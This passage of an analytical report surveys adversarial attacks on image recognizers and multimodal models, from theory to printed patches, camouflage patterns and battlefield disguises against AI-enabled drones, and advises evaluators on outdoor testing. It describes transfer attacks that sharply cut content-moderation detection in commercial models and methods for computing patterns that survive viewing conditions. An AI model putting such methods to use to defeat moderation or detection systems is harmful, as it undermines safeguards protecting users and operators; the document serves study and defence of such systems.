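Resisting attacks may simply take more data. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that for some simple artificial data, robust accuracy requires far more training examples than ordinary accuracy, whatever the model or training method. They found a similar gap on common image collections.

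In an invented example, each of 10,000 pixels averages +1 in pictures of launchers and −1 in pictures of trucks, with random variation that has a standard deviation of 5. A recognizer uses a single picture of a launcher as its weights. These weights contain large random errors, but the errors mostly cancel on a new picture. A typical launcher scores about 10,000, and the recognizer is right more than 99.9% of the time. An adversary who may change each pixel by 0.5 can change every pixel in the direction that lowers the score, so the errors add up instead of canceling. The score can fall by about 20,000, which makes the recognizer label almost every launcher a truck. If the recognizer uses the average of ten launcher pictures, its weights contain smaller errors. The same attack then lowers the score by only about 7,500, and about 99% of the answers remain correct.

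The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) points out that the number of extra images a real recognizer would need depends on the data. But a shortage of images can't be the only cause of adversarial examples. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) trained networks on an artificial visual task with a practically unlimited supply of training images. The remaining ordinary errors were mostly on images near the true boundary between categories, which people also found harder. Adversarial examples still existed almost everywhere, and many were obvious mistakes.

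*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) links these mistakes geometrically to errors on noisy pictures. Suppose a network mislabels 1% of the copies of a picture made by adding random noise with a standard deviation of σ to every pixel value. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is roughly flat, it is about 2.33σ from the original, because 1% of a bell curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. For a color picture with 150,528 values, a typical noisy copy is σ × √150,528, or about 388σ, from the original. The nearest error is therefore less than 1% as far away as a typical noisy copy.

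Even a large improvement in accuracy on noisy images would barely move that error farther away. If the network mislabeled only one noisy copy in a million, the boundary would still be 4.75σ away. On this account, adversarial examples need no special cause, since any recognizer with a small but nonzero error rate in noise will have errors close to the original image.

Kindermans and Staats provide some support for this view. When they allowed only changes that kept the image within the set of realistic pictures for their task, adversarial errors fell by 90%. Most of the attacks had therefore worked by leaving that set, where training had done little to establish the right answer. Training with random noise had a similar effect. However, Goodfellow and colleagues had found that random noise in training hardly helped, as their networks still mislabeled 86% to 90% of attacked digits. In the 2019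 noise study, networks trained on noise also still mislabeled some noisy copies of most test images. The tasks and amounts of data differed, so it is unclear how much noise training helps on ordinary photographs.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offered a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argued that images contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that do help predict the label. Small changes can erase or reverse these patterns. Ordinary training rewards a network for using them, and more images of the same kind will contain more of the same patterns.

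The best evidence for this came from mislabeled pictures. The researchers altered a picture of a dog, for instance, until a network classified it as a cat, and then labeled the picture "cat". To a person, the training set was full of wrong labels. Yet a new network trained only on such pictures could recognize cats in unaltered pictures. If the alterations had only exploited quirks of the first network, the second network should have learned nothing about real cats from them.

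Later work limits this conclusion. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that the fragile patterns were much less useful to networks trained by other methods, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples don't use these patterns and instead exploit flaws specific to one network's weights.

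A more recent explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. For example, a network with two dimensions can store three features as directions 120 degrees apart. Adding one unit of the first feature then changes the reading for each of the other two by cos 120°, or −0.5. An attacker can combine many small effects of this kind to produce a false reading.

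Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that changing the amount of superposition in toy models changed their robustness, and that changing their robustness changed the amount of superposition. In ResNet18, an ordinary image network, they showed only that training on attacked images reduced superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable to attack, but not necessary. It also suggests that attacks transfer because networks trained on similar data arrange their overlapping features in similar ways. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects the reduction in superposition to the work of Ilyas and colleagues, arguing that a network trained on attacked images drops the fragile features, so it has fewer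 features to store and they overlap less.

These explanations can all be partly true, and nobody has shown how much each contributes in a large recognizer. The results of Kindermans and Staats and of Ilyas and colleagues are evidence against the idea that a large enough collection of ordinary images would solve the problem.

### Attacks on leading multimodal models

Multimodal models learn from far more images than the early classifiers did, but they remain vulnerable. In 2026, Jia and colleagues tried to make commercial models describe one picture as if it were another. They computed the changes on five openly available networks, including three versions of CLIP, then sent the altered pictures to the commercial models. No pixel value changed by more than 16/255. The table shows how often the attack succeeded on 1,000 pairs of pictures. The researchers tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini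 3.7 Flash in August 2026.

| Model | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2 |

Six open models from the Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3, MiniCPM-o and LLaVA families did worse, with an average success rate of 86.3% for the attacker.

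Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a different attack on 24 models in *One Attack to Fool Them All*. It succeeded 77.1% of the time on average against ten leading models, four American (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1, GPT 5.4 and Grok 4.3) and six Chinese (GLM-4.6V, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5, MiniMax M3, Qwen 3.5 and Step 3.7). Against the other 14, which included Llama 4, Gemma 3 and Mistral 3.5, its success rate ranged from 49.2% for Seed 2.0 to 95.5% for LLaVA v1.6. In one example, many models described an altered picture of a butterfly as a person in bed with cats. Computing an altered picture took about four minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

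Across six of the leading models, the attack success rate fell from 81.4% when changes were limited to 16/255 to 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255. Using one substitute network instead of three reduced the success rate from 81% to 60%.

The definition of success matters just as much. In both studies, the attacked model described the altered picture and the target picture, and another language model rated how similar the descriptions were. A rating of about 0.5 out of 1 counted as success. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) also reports results with a threshold of 0.9, at which its best attack succeeded only about 3% to 15% of the time on versions of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6, Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3. That was a different attack, so the threshold doesn't explain the whole difference. A strict threshold also rejects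 descriptions that have the right subject but different details.

A targeted attack can fail to produce the answer the attacker chose and still make the model answer incorrectly. Nie and colleagues asked six models questions about pictures, and the models' average accuracy fell from 60.7% on the originals to 16.1% on the altered versions. In a test of content moderation, GPT-5.5 detected 76.3% of the unsafe pictures before the attack and 9.1% after it, while Claude Opus 4.8's detection rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. This threat is realistic because people who upload pictures control the image file and don't need access to the moderator's computers.

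Letting a model reason for longer didn't reliably help. The attack's success rate on GPT-5.5 was 64% without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort.

An attacker who can send pictures to the target may do slightly better than one who can only study an open model. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) covered parts of a picture, compared the model's descriptions, and concentrated their changes where covering the picture affected the description most. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their best success rates were 97% when they studied the target's own answers and 93% when they studied an open model instead.

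Newer models aren't consistently safer. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found the small versions of GPT-5 more resistant than those of GPT-4.1. But in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), the attack worked 69.2% of the time on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7.

Testers should attack the whole model, not only the image encoder, which turns pictures into numbers. *Corrupted but Correct* (2026) reports that an attack can corrupt the visual signal inside a model while barely changing the model's written description of the picture. A test of the encoder alone would count that as a failure, even though the user would still get the right answer.

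All of these attacks edit the image file after the camera has taken the picture. A launcher crew would have to print or paint its pattern instead.

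## Testing printed patches and painted patterns outdoors

Researchers who study printed attacks have mostly used adversarial patches, which are patterns computed to mislead a recognizer when placed on or near an object. A patch covers only part of the picture, but it can be as conspicuous as its maker likes.

### What a pattern must survive

A printed or painted pattern loses detail with distance. Suppose it consists of one-centimeter squares, and each pixel of a drone's camera covers a patch of ground 10 centimeters across. Each pixel blends about 100 squares into a single color. If the drone doubles its height, each pixel covers four times the area, and a panel that filled 100 pixels fills only 25. A sharper camera or a longer lens restores the detail, so the height at which a pattern stops working depends on the camera.

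A pattern looks compressed when viewed at an angle. A flat panel seen from 60 degrees off the vertical looks half as long as it does from straight above. Sun, shade and haze change the pattern's brightness and contrast, and the camera adds noise. Printers also can't reproduce every color a screen can show. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) printed and scanned a chart of 216 colors, which came out about 46% less vivid on average than requested.

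A small shift is enough to ruin an attack computed for a single image. In the earlier example, an adversary lowered a launcher's score by 3 by raising or lowering each of 10,000 pixels by 0.03, depending on the sign of its weight. If a slight camera movement shifts the picture by one pixel, the recognizer multiplies each change by the neighboring pixel's weight instead. Unless neighboring weights tend to have the same sign, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically changes by only about 0.03 instead of 3.

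### Averaging an attack over many views

The standard remedy for the attacker is expectation over transformation, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. Instead of looking for a pattern that fools the recognizer in one picture, the attacker looks for one that does well on average over many conditions. Let *t* be a random combination of distance, angle, light and noise, and let *t*(*x*′) be the picture that the camera would take of the altered object *x*′ under those conditions. The attacker then chooses *x*′ to maximize

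average over *t* of [log(probability of the wrong label for *t*(*x*′)) − λ × visible difference between *t*(*x*′) and *t*(*x*)]

Here *x* is the unaltered object, and λ is the weight the attacker gives to keeping the change inconspicuous. Nobody can compute the average over every possible condition, so at each step the program picks a few conditions at random and adjusts the pattern in the direction that helps the attack most across them.

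In the 10,000-pixel example, suppose that the picture could be in any of four positions, and that every weight is 0.01 in size with a random sign. For each pixel of the pattern, the adversary averages the four weights that the recognizer might apply and changes the pixel in the direction that lowers the score on average. Positive and negative weights partly cancel, so these averages have a mean size of only 0.00375. The score falls by 0.03 × 10,000 × 0.00375, or about 1.1, in all four positions, compared with 3 when the adversary knows the position. A launcher with a score of 2 would still be recognized as a launcher, so the adversary has to double the change to each pixel, which lowers the score to about −0.25. Athalye and colleagues also found in their experiments that a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change.

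The best-known result in "Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" is a 3D-printed turtle with a surface pattern that made Google's Inception-v3 classifier label it a rifle. The researchers had picked the label "rifle" at random. In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, the classifier labeled the turtle a rifle 82 times, gave another wrong label 16 times and labeled it correctly twice. A baseball patterned to be classified as an espresso worked less well, with 59 photographs labeled espresso, 31 given another wrong label and 10 labeled correctly. The classifier correctly labeled prints of both objects without the altered patterns every time, so the printing itself hadn't caused the errors.

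The turtle fooled the classifier because the averaging covered the printing and viewing conditions. The program computed how the painted surface would look from any side, and it also varied the light, the camera noise and the printer's color errors. These approximations were rough but good enough. Athalye and colleagues point out that the method guarantees nothing outside the conditions the attacker has chosen, and they included only a narrow range of distances. They also had full knowledge of the classifier.

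Even with good averaging, a pattern designed to work across many scenes is much weaker than one designed for a single scene. Shrestha and colleagues tested this on 24 simulated overhead pictures with a segmentation model, which labels every pixel rather than drawing boxes. When they computed a separate printable pattern for each picture, the model missed the vehicle in all 24. When they used a single pattern designed for every vehicle, height and position, the model missed the vehicle in 10 of the 24.

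### Stop signs, pedestrians and parked cars

Early patch experiments took place at ground level. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues described stickers that made a classifier misread stop signs, and in 2019, Thys and colleagues hid people from the detector YOLOv2 with printed cardboard. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) notes in its review of earlier work that attacks on YOLOv2 didn't carry over well to its successor, YOLOv3. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) describes 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle, in which patches worn by people worked best 1 to 1.5 meters from the camera. A camera beside a door might be that close, but a surveillance drone would be farther away.

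*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, June 2026) compared simulation with outdoor results for vehicles seen from above. Woo and Lee assumed a white-box attacker and attacked a version of YOLOv3 trained further on overhead pictures of cars. Their patterns lowered the detector's objectness score, which is its confidence that a box contains any object.

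The placement that did best in simulation did not do best outdoors. It lowered the scores of simulated cars by 85.5% on average, compared with 72.6% for a second placement. On a real street, it lowered cars' scores by 57% and 25%, while the second placement lowered them by 66% to 80%. Woo and Lee suggest that the first placement depended more on exact alignment, which a person laying out printed paper can't guarantee.

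Woo and Lee credit the outdoor measurements to Du and colleagues, who had published the same figures in 2021. They put printed patterns on or near three cars and filmed them from a tenth-floor balcony about 40 meters up and from a drone at 60 meters. They had computed the patterns from pictures of the same street and car park, an advantage that a crew on the move would rarely have.

The detector is also old. YOLOv3 dates from 2018, and recent YOLO versions no longer compute a separate objectness score, so an attacker would have to target a different output. The result is good evidence that simulations can rank attacks wrongly, but little evidence of how a current detector would perform.

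It's also unclear how much of the outdoor effect came from computing the pattern. In a simulation of the car park, Du and colleagues found that even a random pattern lowered the scores by 51% on average. In the real car park, their computed patterns lowered the scores of the three cars by 79%, 49% and 25%, so on two of the cars they did no better than a random pattern had in simulation. Du and colleagues didn't print any random patterns, so their results don't allow a proper comparison.

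Woo and Lee's simulations show a similar effect. The detector's mean average precision was 56 without any pattern. Random patterns lowered it to between 20 and 40, depending on the placement, and computed patterns lowered it to between 4 and 11. In two of the three placements, the random pattern lowered precision by more than half as much as the computed one did.

Their results also depend on the measure. They computed two versions of each pattern, and in all three placements, the version that lowered objectness scores more reduced mean average precision less. The average score can fall substantially without the detector missing any cars. For example, if a pattern cuts a car's score by 25%, from 0.9 to about 0.68, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 still draws the box.

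### A printable pattern and a plain one

Shrestha and colleagues computed patterns for a decal on top of a vehicle, using only colors that their printer could reproduce. They tested the patterns on three simulated vehicles that they hadn't used in the calculation. They also put an ordinary design of the same size on the same simulated vehicles, a control that the earlier outdoor test lacked.

The computed decal had little more effect on the four detectors in the study than the plain decal. With the computed decal, the detectors missed between 3% and 5% of the vehicles they had previously found, and with the plain decal, between 1% and 5%. For the detector FCOS, the figures were 5.3% and 4.9%. Reporting only the 5.3% would wrongly suggest that the computed pattern caused the whole loss, when the plain decal caused nearly as much.

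Segmentation models were more vulnerable, but to varying degrees. DeepLabv3 lost 77% of the vehicles with the computed decal and 17% with the plain one. The other five conventional segmentation models lost between about 2% and 20% with the computed decal.

The decal's success depended heavily on the camera's height and angle. With the camera pointed almost straight down, the decal succeeded against one of the models it was designed for 69% of the time from 19 to 30 meters up, but 4% of the time from 50 to 63 meters. Across all heights, its success rate fell from 29% for views within 10 degrees of vertical to zero for views more than 60 degrees from vertical.

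The researchers then printed the decal, stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed each with and without it. In 21 pairs of photographs that matched the simulated heights, the detector found the vehicle every time. If the decal's true success rate is *p*, the chance of 21 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)²¹. This falls to 5% when *p* is 13.3%, so they report 13.3% as the upper limit on *p*.

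That limit is too high to show that printing ruined the attack, because the researchers expected a success rate of only 12.1% from simulation. The correct limit may be higher still, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions, and pictures from the same position tend to give the same result. With seven independent trials, the limit would be about 35%. The decal also succeeded in one photograph from a lower simulated height, which the researchers excluded from the calculation because it was outside the range. They warn against citing their figure as a limit for full-size vehicles outdoors.

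### Patterns in camouflage colors

A brightly colored patch may fool a detector but still catch an analyst's eye. Researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer IOSB therefore restricted the attacker to camouflage colors in *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams*, presented at a military conference in 2026. Their program computed patterns of irregular cells that resemble splinter camouflage. It could move the cells but couldn't change the set of colors.

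The researchers replaced the clothes of computer-generated people with the patterns and compared them with random cells in the same colors. The detector's average precision was 59 to 70 with the random patterns and 26 to 29 with the computed ones, so the calculation itself clearly had a large effect. The effect also carried over to other detectors. Across versions 9 to 12 of YOLO, average precision fell by a mean of 37 points, though the most resistant model lost only 18. However, the patterns needed to cover a lot of the body. When pasted onto ordinary photographs as patches, the computed patterns lowered average precision by only 2 to 7 points more than the random ones.

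The effect also depended on the colors, and nearly all of it disappeared when the researchers kept the shapes but swapped in a different set of camouflage colors. Changing a single color slightly weakened it less. This matters outdoors because printing, sunlight and mud all change colors, though usually less than a complete swap does. The researchers did not test the patterns physically and do not claim that they would hide a real soldier.

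*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a study from Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army Research Laboratory, describes an image generator trained to repaint whole vehicles so that they resemble their surroundings and mislead a detector. On overhead pictures of cars, the average precision of two detectors not used to train the generator fell from between 95 and 97 to between 19 and 39. Multimodal models recognized a vehicle in 96% of the original pictures but in only about 11% of the repainted ones.

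These are large effects on unseen recognizers, but they are measured mainly against ordinary cars. A car that looks like grass or trees would be harder to recognize even if its pattern hadn't been computed to fool a recognizer. The generator also repaints each picture separately, so it doesn't produce one paint scheme that works from every side. Fang and colleagues did their physical test by projecting the images onto small 3D-printed models and photographing them with a phone. The detector's confidence fell clearly, but projecting images in a laboratory avoids most of the problems of paint on a full-size vehicle.

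### RAND's trials

The most direct study of whether an army could use such attacks is *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, an older report from RAND, a US research organization. In it, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues imagined an enemy trying to hide a valuable vehicle from American aircraft that used AI to process their sensor data.

They first measured how much the enemy would gain from information about the recognizer. They trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, and attacked it with the fast gradient sign method. The classifier was 73% accurate on unaltered pictures.

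| What the attacker has | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| The complete model | 8% |
| The training images and the network's design | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training images only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

An attacker who had neither the model's design nor its training images had to guess the design and train a substitute network on other pictures. When the researchers blurred those pictures to imitate an enemy with a different camera, the defender's model was 20% accurate under attack. Secrecy therefore helped the defender very little in this test. But these attacks changed every pixel in the image file, and Zhang and colleagues caution that the figures may not apply to other models.

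For the field trials, the researchers drove a Jeep around a remote property with high desert and dense foliage while a professional photographer filmed it with a drone at heights from ground level to 400 feet. They attached printed patches to the Jeep or laid them along its route, then ran the video through three detectors whose inner workings they knew completely. They had used expectation over transformation to prepare the patches for changes in scale.

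Adding the patches to the pictures by computer cut detection almost to zero for all three detectors. The printed patches disturbed the detectors at low heights, but the effect disappeared above about 100 feet, where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. A successful attack didn't always hide the Jeep. In one example from about 100 feet, the detectors drew boxes around it as two objects instead of one, and an analyst who looked at those boxes would still have found it.

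None of the three detectors had a category for Jeeps, two hadn't been designed for desert scenes, and one often labeled the Jeep a building. But all three marked it as some kind of object in most frames without patches, so the researchers could still see whether the patches made a difference.

Zhang and colleagues calculated that hiding a vehicle from aircraft much farther away would require patches at least the size of football fields. They also pointed out that video gives the detector many chances to find the vehicle. At 30 frames a second, a patch that works in 99% of frames still fails about every 3.3 seconds, which could be enough to track the vehicle. That estimate assumes the failures are spread fairly evenly. If the patch works from one side and fails from the other, the detector might miss the vehicle for a minute and then find it in every frame.

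The researchers also simulated metal reflectors on vehicles in radar images. The reflectors lowered a detector's mean average precision from 57 to 32, but retraining raised it to 56.

They concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. Such attacks require a lot of knowledge and are hard to carry out, and other ways of hiding are often "less expensive, more practical, and more effective". Comparing several sensors would reduce the risk further.

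### How well the verdict has held up

The 2026 results mostly support RAND on small printed patches. Simulated decals lost nearly all of their effect by 50 to 63 meters, detectors reacted little more to computed decals than to plain ones, and the printed decals on model vehicles failed in all 21 pairs. Ordinary concealment looks strong by comparison. In the Dutch test of military vehicles, foliage without any computed pattern lowered the detector's mean average precision by about 32 points.

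But patterns can work beyond the 100-foot limit. Du and colleagues lowered detection scores at distances of 40 and 60 meters, or about 130 and 200 feet. The limit depends on how many pixels the pattern fills, and a sharper camera captures both the vehicle and the pattern in more detail. RAND was mainly concerned with distant surveillance aircraft, but a small attack drone that chooses its own target flies toward it and eventually comes within range of a pattern that was too small to matter from far away.

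Zhang and colleagues also thought it wasn't feasible to work such a pattern into a moving vehicle's camouflage paint. The Fraunhofer and Carnegie Mellon results make this less certain. Both used patterns that cover most of the object and fooled detectors the attacker hadn't studied, which weakens the argument that these attacks need detailed knowledge of the detector. If a crew is going to paint its vehicle anyway, a computed pattern might cost little more than an ordinary one. Until somebody paints a full-size vehicle and films it from the air, it's reasonable to treat this as an open risk that hasn't been demonstrated.

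RAND's verdict doesn't cover decoys, which the researchers left for future work. Some of their arguments would be weaker for decoys. A decoy can be large and stay in one place, so the size of the pattern is less of an obstacle. Video also makes a decoy's task easier. To stay hidden, a vehicle must fool the detector in nearly every frame, but a decoy that causes a false alarm in only 1% of frames would still raise one about every 3.3 seconds, unless the software waits for several detections in a row. The turtle is closer to a decoy than to a hidden vehicle, since the aim was to make the classifier report something that wasn't there. An army may still prefer a plywood launcher because it could also fool people.

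### What to demand of an outdoor test

Three studies tested printed patches with vehicles seen from above, but none provides everything an evaluator needs. The table covers only the physical part of each.

| Test | Vehicles | Plain pattern for comparison | Distances and angles | Unseen detector | Count of complete misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Three cars | Only in simulation | Two heights | No | Yes, by video frame |
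| Zhang and colleagues | One Jeep | No | Ground level to 400 feet | No | No rate given |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Two die-cast models | Only in simulation | Several simulated heights, nearly vertical views | No | Yes |

An evaluator should ask for at least three versions of every scene: the bare vehicle, the vehicle with a plain pattern of the same size and similar colors, and the vehicle with the computed pattern. Suppose the detector finds 95% of the bare vehicles, 70% of those with the plain pattern and 60% of those with the computed one. The computed pattern lowers detection by 35 percentage points, but 25 of those points come from covering the surface and only 10 from the computed design. Either effect helps a commander hide a vehicle, but the defender needs to know how much each contributes, because a program that looks for computed patches may do nothing against a plain tarpaulin.

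The tester should cover the heights and angles from which the system will be used, and report the results for each combination separately. An average over all heights could hide the fact that a pattern works nearly every time from 25 meters and almost never from 60. At least one detector should be a model that the pattern's makers have never used, preferably a recent one. The tester should also run a white-box test on the system itself.

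The results should include the share of vehicles the detector missed completely at the threshold analysts use in practice, along with the change in its scores. They should separately count boxes in the wrong place, multiple boxes on one vehicle, and wrong labels. For video, they should also include the longest time the detector lost each vehicle, because a gap of a few frames rarely matters, but a gap of several minutes may let the vehicle escape.

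Finally, the evaluator should check how many separate trials there were. Thousands of frames of one parked car amount to little more than one trial. If a pattern fails in all of 59 independent trials, with different vehicles, places and flights, the tester can be 95% confident that its success rate under those conditions is below 5%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the tester would need 299 trials with no successes.

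## Letting people try to fool the system by any means

A program that computes adversarial patterns can change only the numbers its programmers let it change, such as the colors of a patch, so it can't come up with a trick like crawling under a cardboard box. People search much less thoroughly because they can't compute gradients in their heads, but they can consider any action and immediately find out whether it is physically possible. A red team is a group of people assigned to defeat a system in this way so that its owners learn where it is weak.

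### Eight Marines and a robot

The best-known example comes from *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), a book by the defense analyst Paul Scharre. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it with comments from Scharre. The system in the example belonged to Squad X, a program of the research agency DARPA. According to DARPA's *Squad X Improves Situational Awareness, Coordination for Dismounted Units* (2018), the program gave infantry squads autonomous air and ground vehicles to help them detect threats. Part of the work was recognizing people approaching the squad in complex urban surroundings.

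For six days, a squad of Marines walked around in front of the system to provide training data. On the seventh day, Phil Root of DARPA challenged them to reach the robot and touch it without being detected. None of the eight Marines was detected, Root told Scharre. Two somersaulted for 300 meters (300 yards in WashU's *The AI battlefield*, 2023). Two hid under a cardboard box, giggling loudly enough for Root to hear. One stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him. The retelling doesn't describe what the other three did.

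Under Root's rule, even one detection anywhere along the way would have lost the game. All eight attempts succeeded, so the tricks worked for long stretches and at every distance down to zero.

Neither account explains which features the system relied on, so the second column of this table is an inference. The last column suggests how a tester could check that inference.

| Trick | Cue it probably removed | What the camera could still see | How to check |
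|---|---|---|---|
| Somersaulting | Upright posture and the rhythm of walking | A whole person coming closer | Have people stand still, then walk bent over |
| Cardboard box | Head, limbs and the outline of the body | A box that moves | Raise the box step by step until the legs show |
| Fir tree | Outline of the body, with branches as evidence for something else | A tree that moves | Remove the branches a few at a time |

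Root's explanation supports the first row. He told Scharre that a tank looks like a tank even when it moves, while a walking person looks different from a standing one. From six days of watching people walk, the system would have learned a lot about walking people but little about people in general.

In all three tricks, something was obviously coming closer. A simple motion alarm would probably have reacted to the box, though also to stray dogs. The system apparently didn't flag an approaching object unless it looked like a person.

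The Marines may also have had inside knowledge. If the eight players came from the squad that had spent six days in front of the sensor, they knew what it had learned from. An enemy patrol wouldn't know that, although it could guess that a system for spotting people had learned mostly from people on foot.

The story leaves out details an evaluator needs. Neither retelling mentions false alarms or reports how many Marines the system detected on the seventh day when they simply walked. If the light or the sensor's position had changed, the system might have missed them too, and the box would explain less of the system's failure. Both retellings draw on the same book, which relies on Root's recollection, and neither gives the date of the game. DARPA tested Squad X equipment with Marines at Twentynine Palms, California, in 2018, and DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate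 Battlespace* (2019) describes another field test there, but the game may have happened at some other time.

Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not reflect what AI could do in 2023, and models have improved a great deal since then. Li and colleagues found that the best large models now outperform people on some very strange distortions, so one of them might well notice boots under a moving box. The trial is more useful as a lesson in testing, because one day of trying to fool the system exposed gaps that six days of careful data collection had left open. The only props needed were a box and a small tree.

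### Tires on bombers

Armies at war try out disguises all the time, but outsiders who see a disguise usually don't learn whether it worked. A satellite photograph from August 28, 2023, shows a Russian Tu-95 bomber at the Engels-2 air base with tires spread over its wings and the top of its fuselage. Pictures of other Russian aircraft covered in tires appeared later.

Observers disagreed about why Russia put tires on its aircraft. Some thought the tires gave physical protection against drones. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) argues that they were meant to confuse missiles that compare camera images with a stored library. The timing fits this explanation, because Ukraine had recently begun using several missiles with infrared cameras of this kind. But a missile can match images without a trained neural network, so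 even proof that the tires had saved a bomber from such a missile wouldn't show that they fool the recognizers in modern drones.

Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which is responsible for American operations in the Middle East, made the strongest statement about recognizers. At a public discussion in September 2024, transcribed in CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), she said that when somebody has put tires on a plane's wings and you look for it from above, "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

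Moore called the tires a "classic unclassified example" and didn't mention Russia, so The War Zone went too far in taking her remark as confirmation of Russia's purpose. She was making a point about how quickly users can get a model retrained, since an enemy who finds that tires no longer work can put something else on the wings. Her job gave her good reason to know how military models behave, so the remark is decent evidence that tires have confused some of them, but she didn't name a model or say how often it happened.

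Anyone with access to an airfield could measure the effect fairly easily by photographing the same parked aircraft from above with bare wings, with tires on the wings, and with the same tires on the ground beside it. The third setup would show whether the tires matter because they cover the aircraft or because they clutter the scene.

Russia has also painted silhouettes of bombers on the tarmac at Engels, presumably to draw missiles away from the real ones. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, doubted that such simple decoys would work for his own service. According to The War Zone, he said that an opponent with advanced algorithms would immediately discount an inflatable F-35, and that decoys have to imitate an aircraft's signature and the activity around it. Allvin and Moore could both be right, because hiding a plane only requires spoiling the cues that the recognizer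 depends on, while a decoy has to reproduce enough of them.

### Striped trucks

By June 1, 2026, pictures of Russian trucks with white stripes were circulating on social media. The War Zone's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* identifies two makes of heavy truck and at least two patterns, one with broad zebra stripes and one with leaf-like swirls. The paint covers most of each truck, including the wheels and tires. British artists devised similar "dazzle" patterns for ships in 1917, but those were meant to make it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's course and speed.

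The trucks had become targets well behind the front. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, Ukrainian drones were hitting vehicles up to 200 kilometers away, on roads that civilians also use. One model, the American-made Hornet, reportedly lets an operator choose an object, which the software may have flagged, and then completes the attack by itself.

The purpose of the stripes is clearer than that of the tires. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) reproduces a post reporting that Russian military Telegram channels described the paint as a way to make trucks harder for AI-assisted drones to identify.

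It is unclear whether the painted patterns work. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that they would certainly affect a detector if they were missing from its training images. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin agreed, saying that the paint takes a truck outside the distribution of images the recognizer was trained on. He expected the benefit to be brief, because Ukraine could retrain the recognizer on thousands of pictures of striped trucks, though Russia could then change the pattern. Both men were reasoning from how networks learn in general, and neither reported a test on the software in a Ukrainian drone.

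Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said on June 3 that the paint would "not prevent us in any way" from burning the trucks. He gave no figures, and a commander would have reason to say this even if it were false. His drones may also have human pilots who can recognize the truck despite the paint. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defense technology initiative, told RFE/RL that both sides keep adapting, but declined to discuss specifics.

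None of these reports includes detection rates for striped and plain trucks. The laboratory results are mixed. Even random patterns greatly reduced a detector's precision in Woo and Lee's simulations, but the plain decal tested by Shrestha and colleagues caused detectors to miss few vehicles. Stripes over a whole truck cover much more of it than a decal does, and their effect on a real drone could be anywhere between these two results.

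Russia also tried a disguise that may be harder to counter. In UNITED24 Media's *Russian military hides supply trucks as civilian vehicles to evade Ukrainian drones*, a monitoring project reports growing use of military supply vehicles that look civilian. De Cubber had pointed out that developers who train a system on military buses don't want it to react to school buses, and a civilian disguise exploits that restriction. If the disguise is good enough, more training images can't solve the problem, because a recognizer that flagged the disguised truck would also flag real civilian ones. The change of tactics doesn't prove that the stripes had failed, since it coincided with new restrictions on freight traffic toward Crimea.

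### Mannequins at false positions

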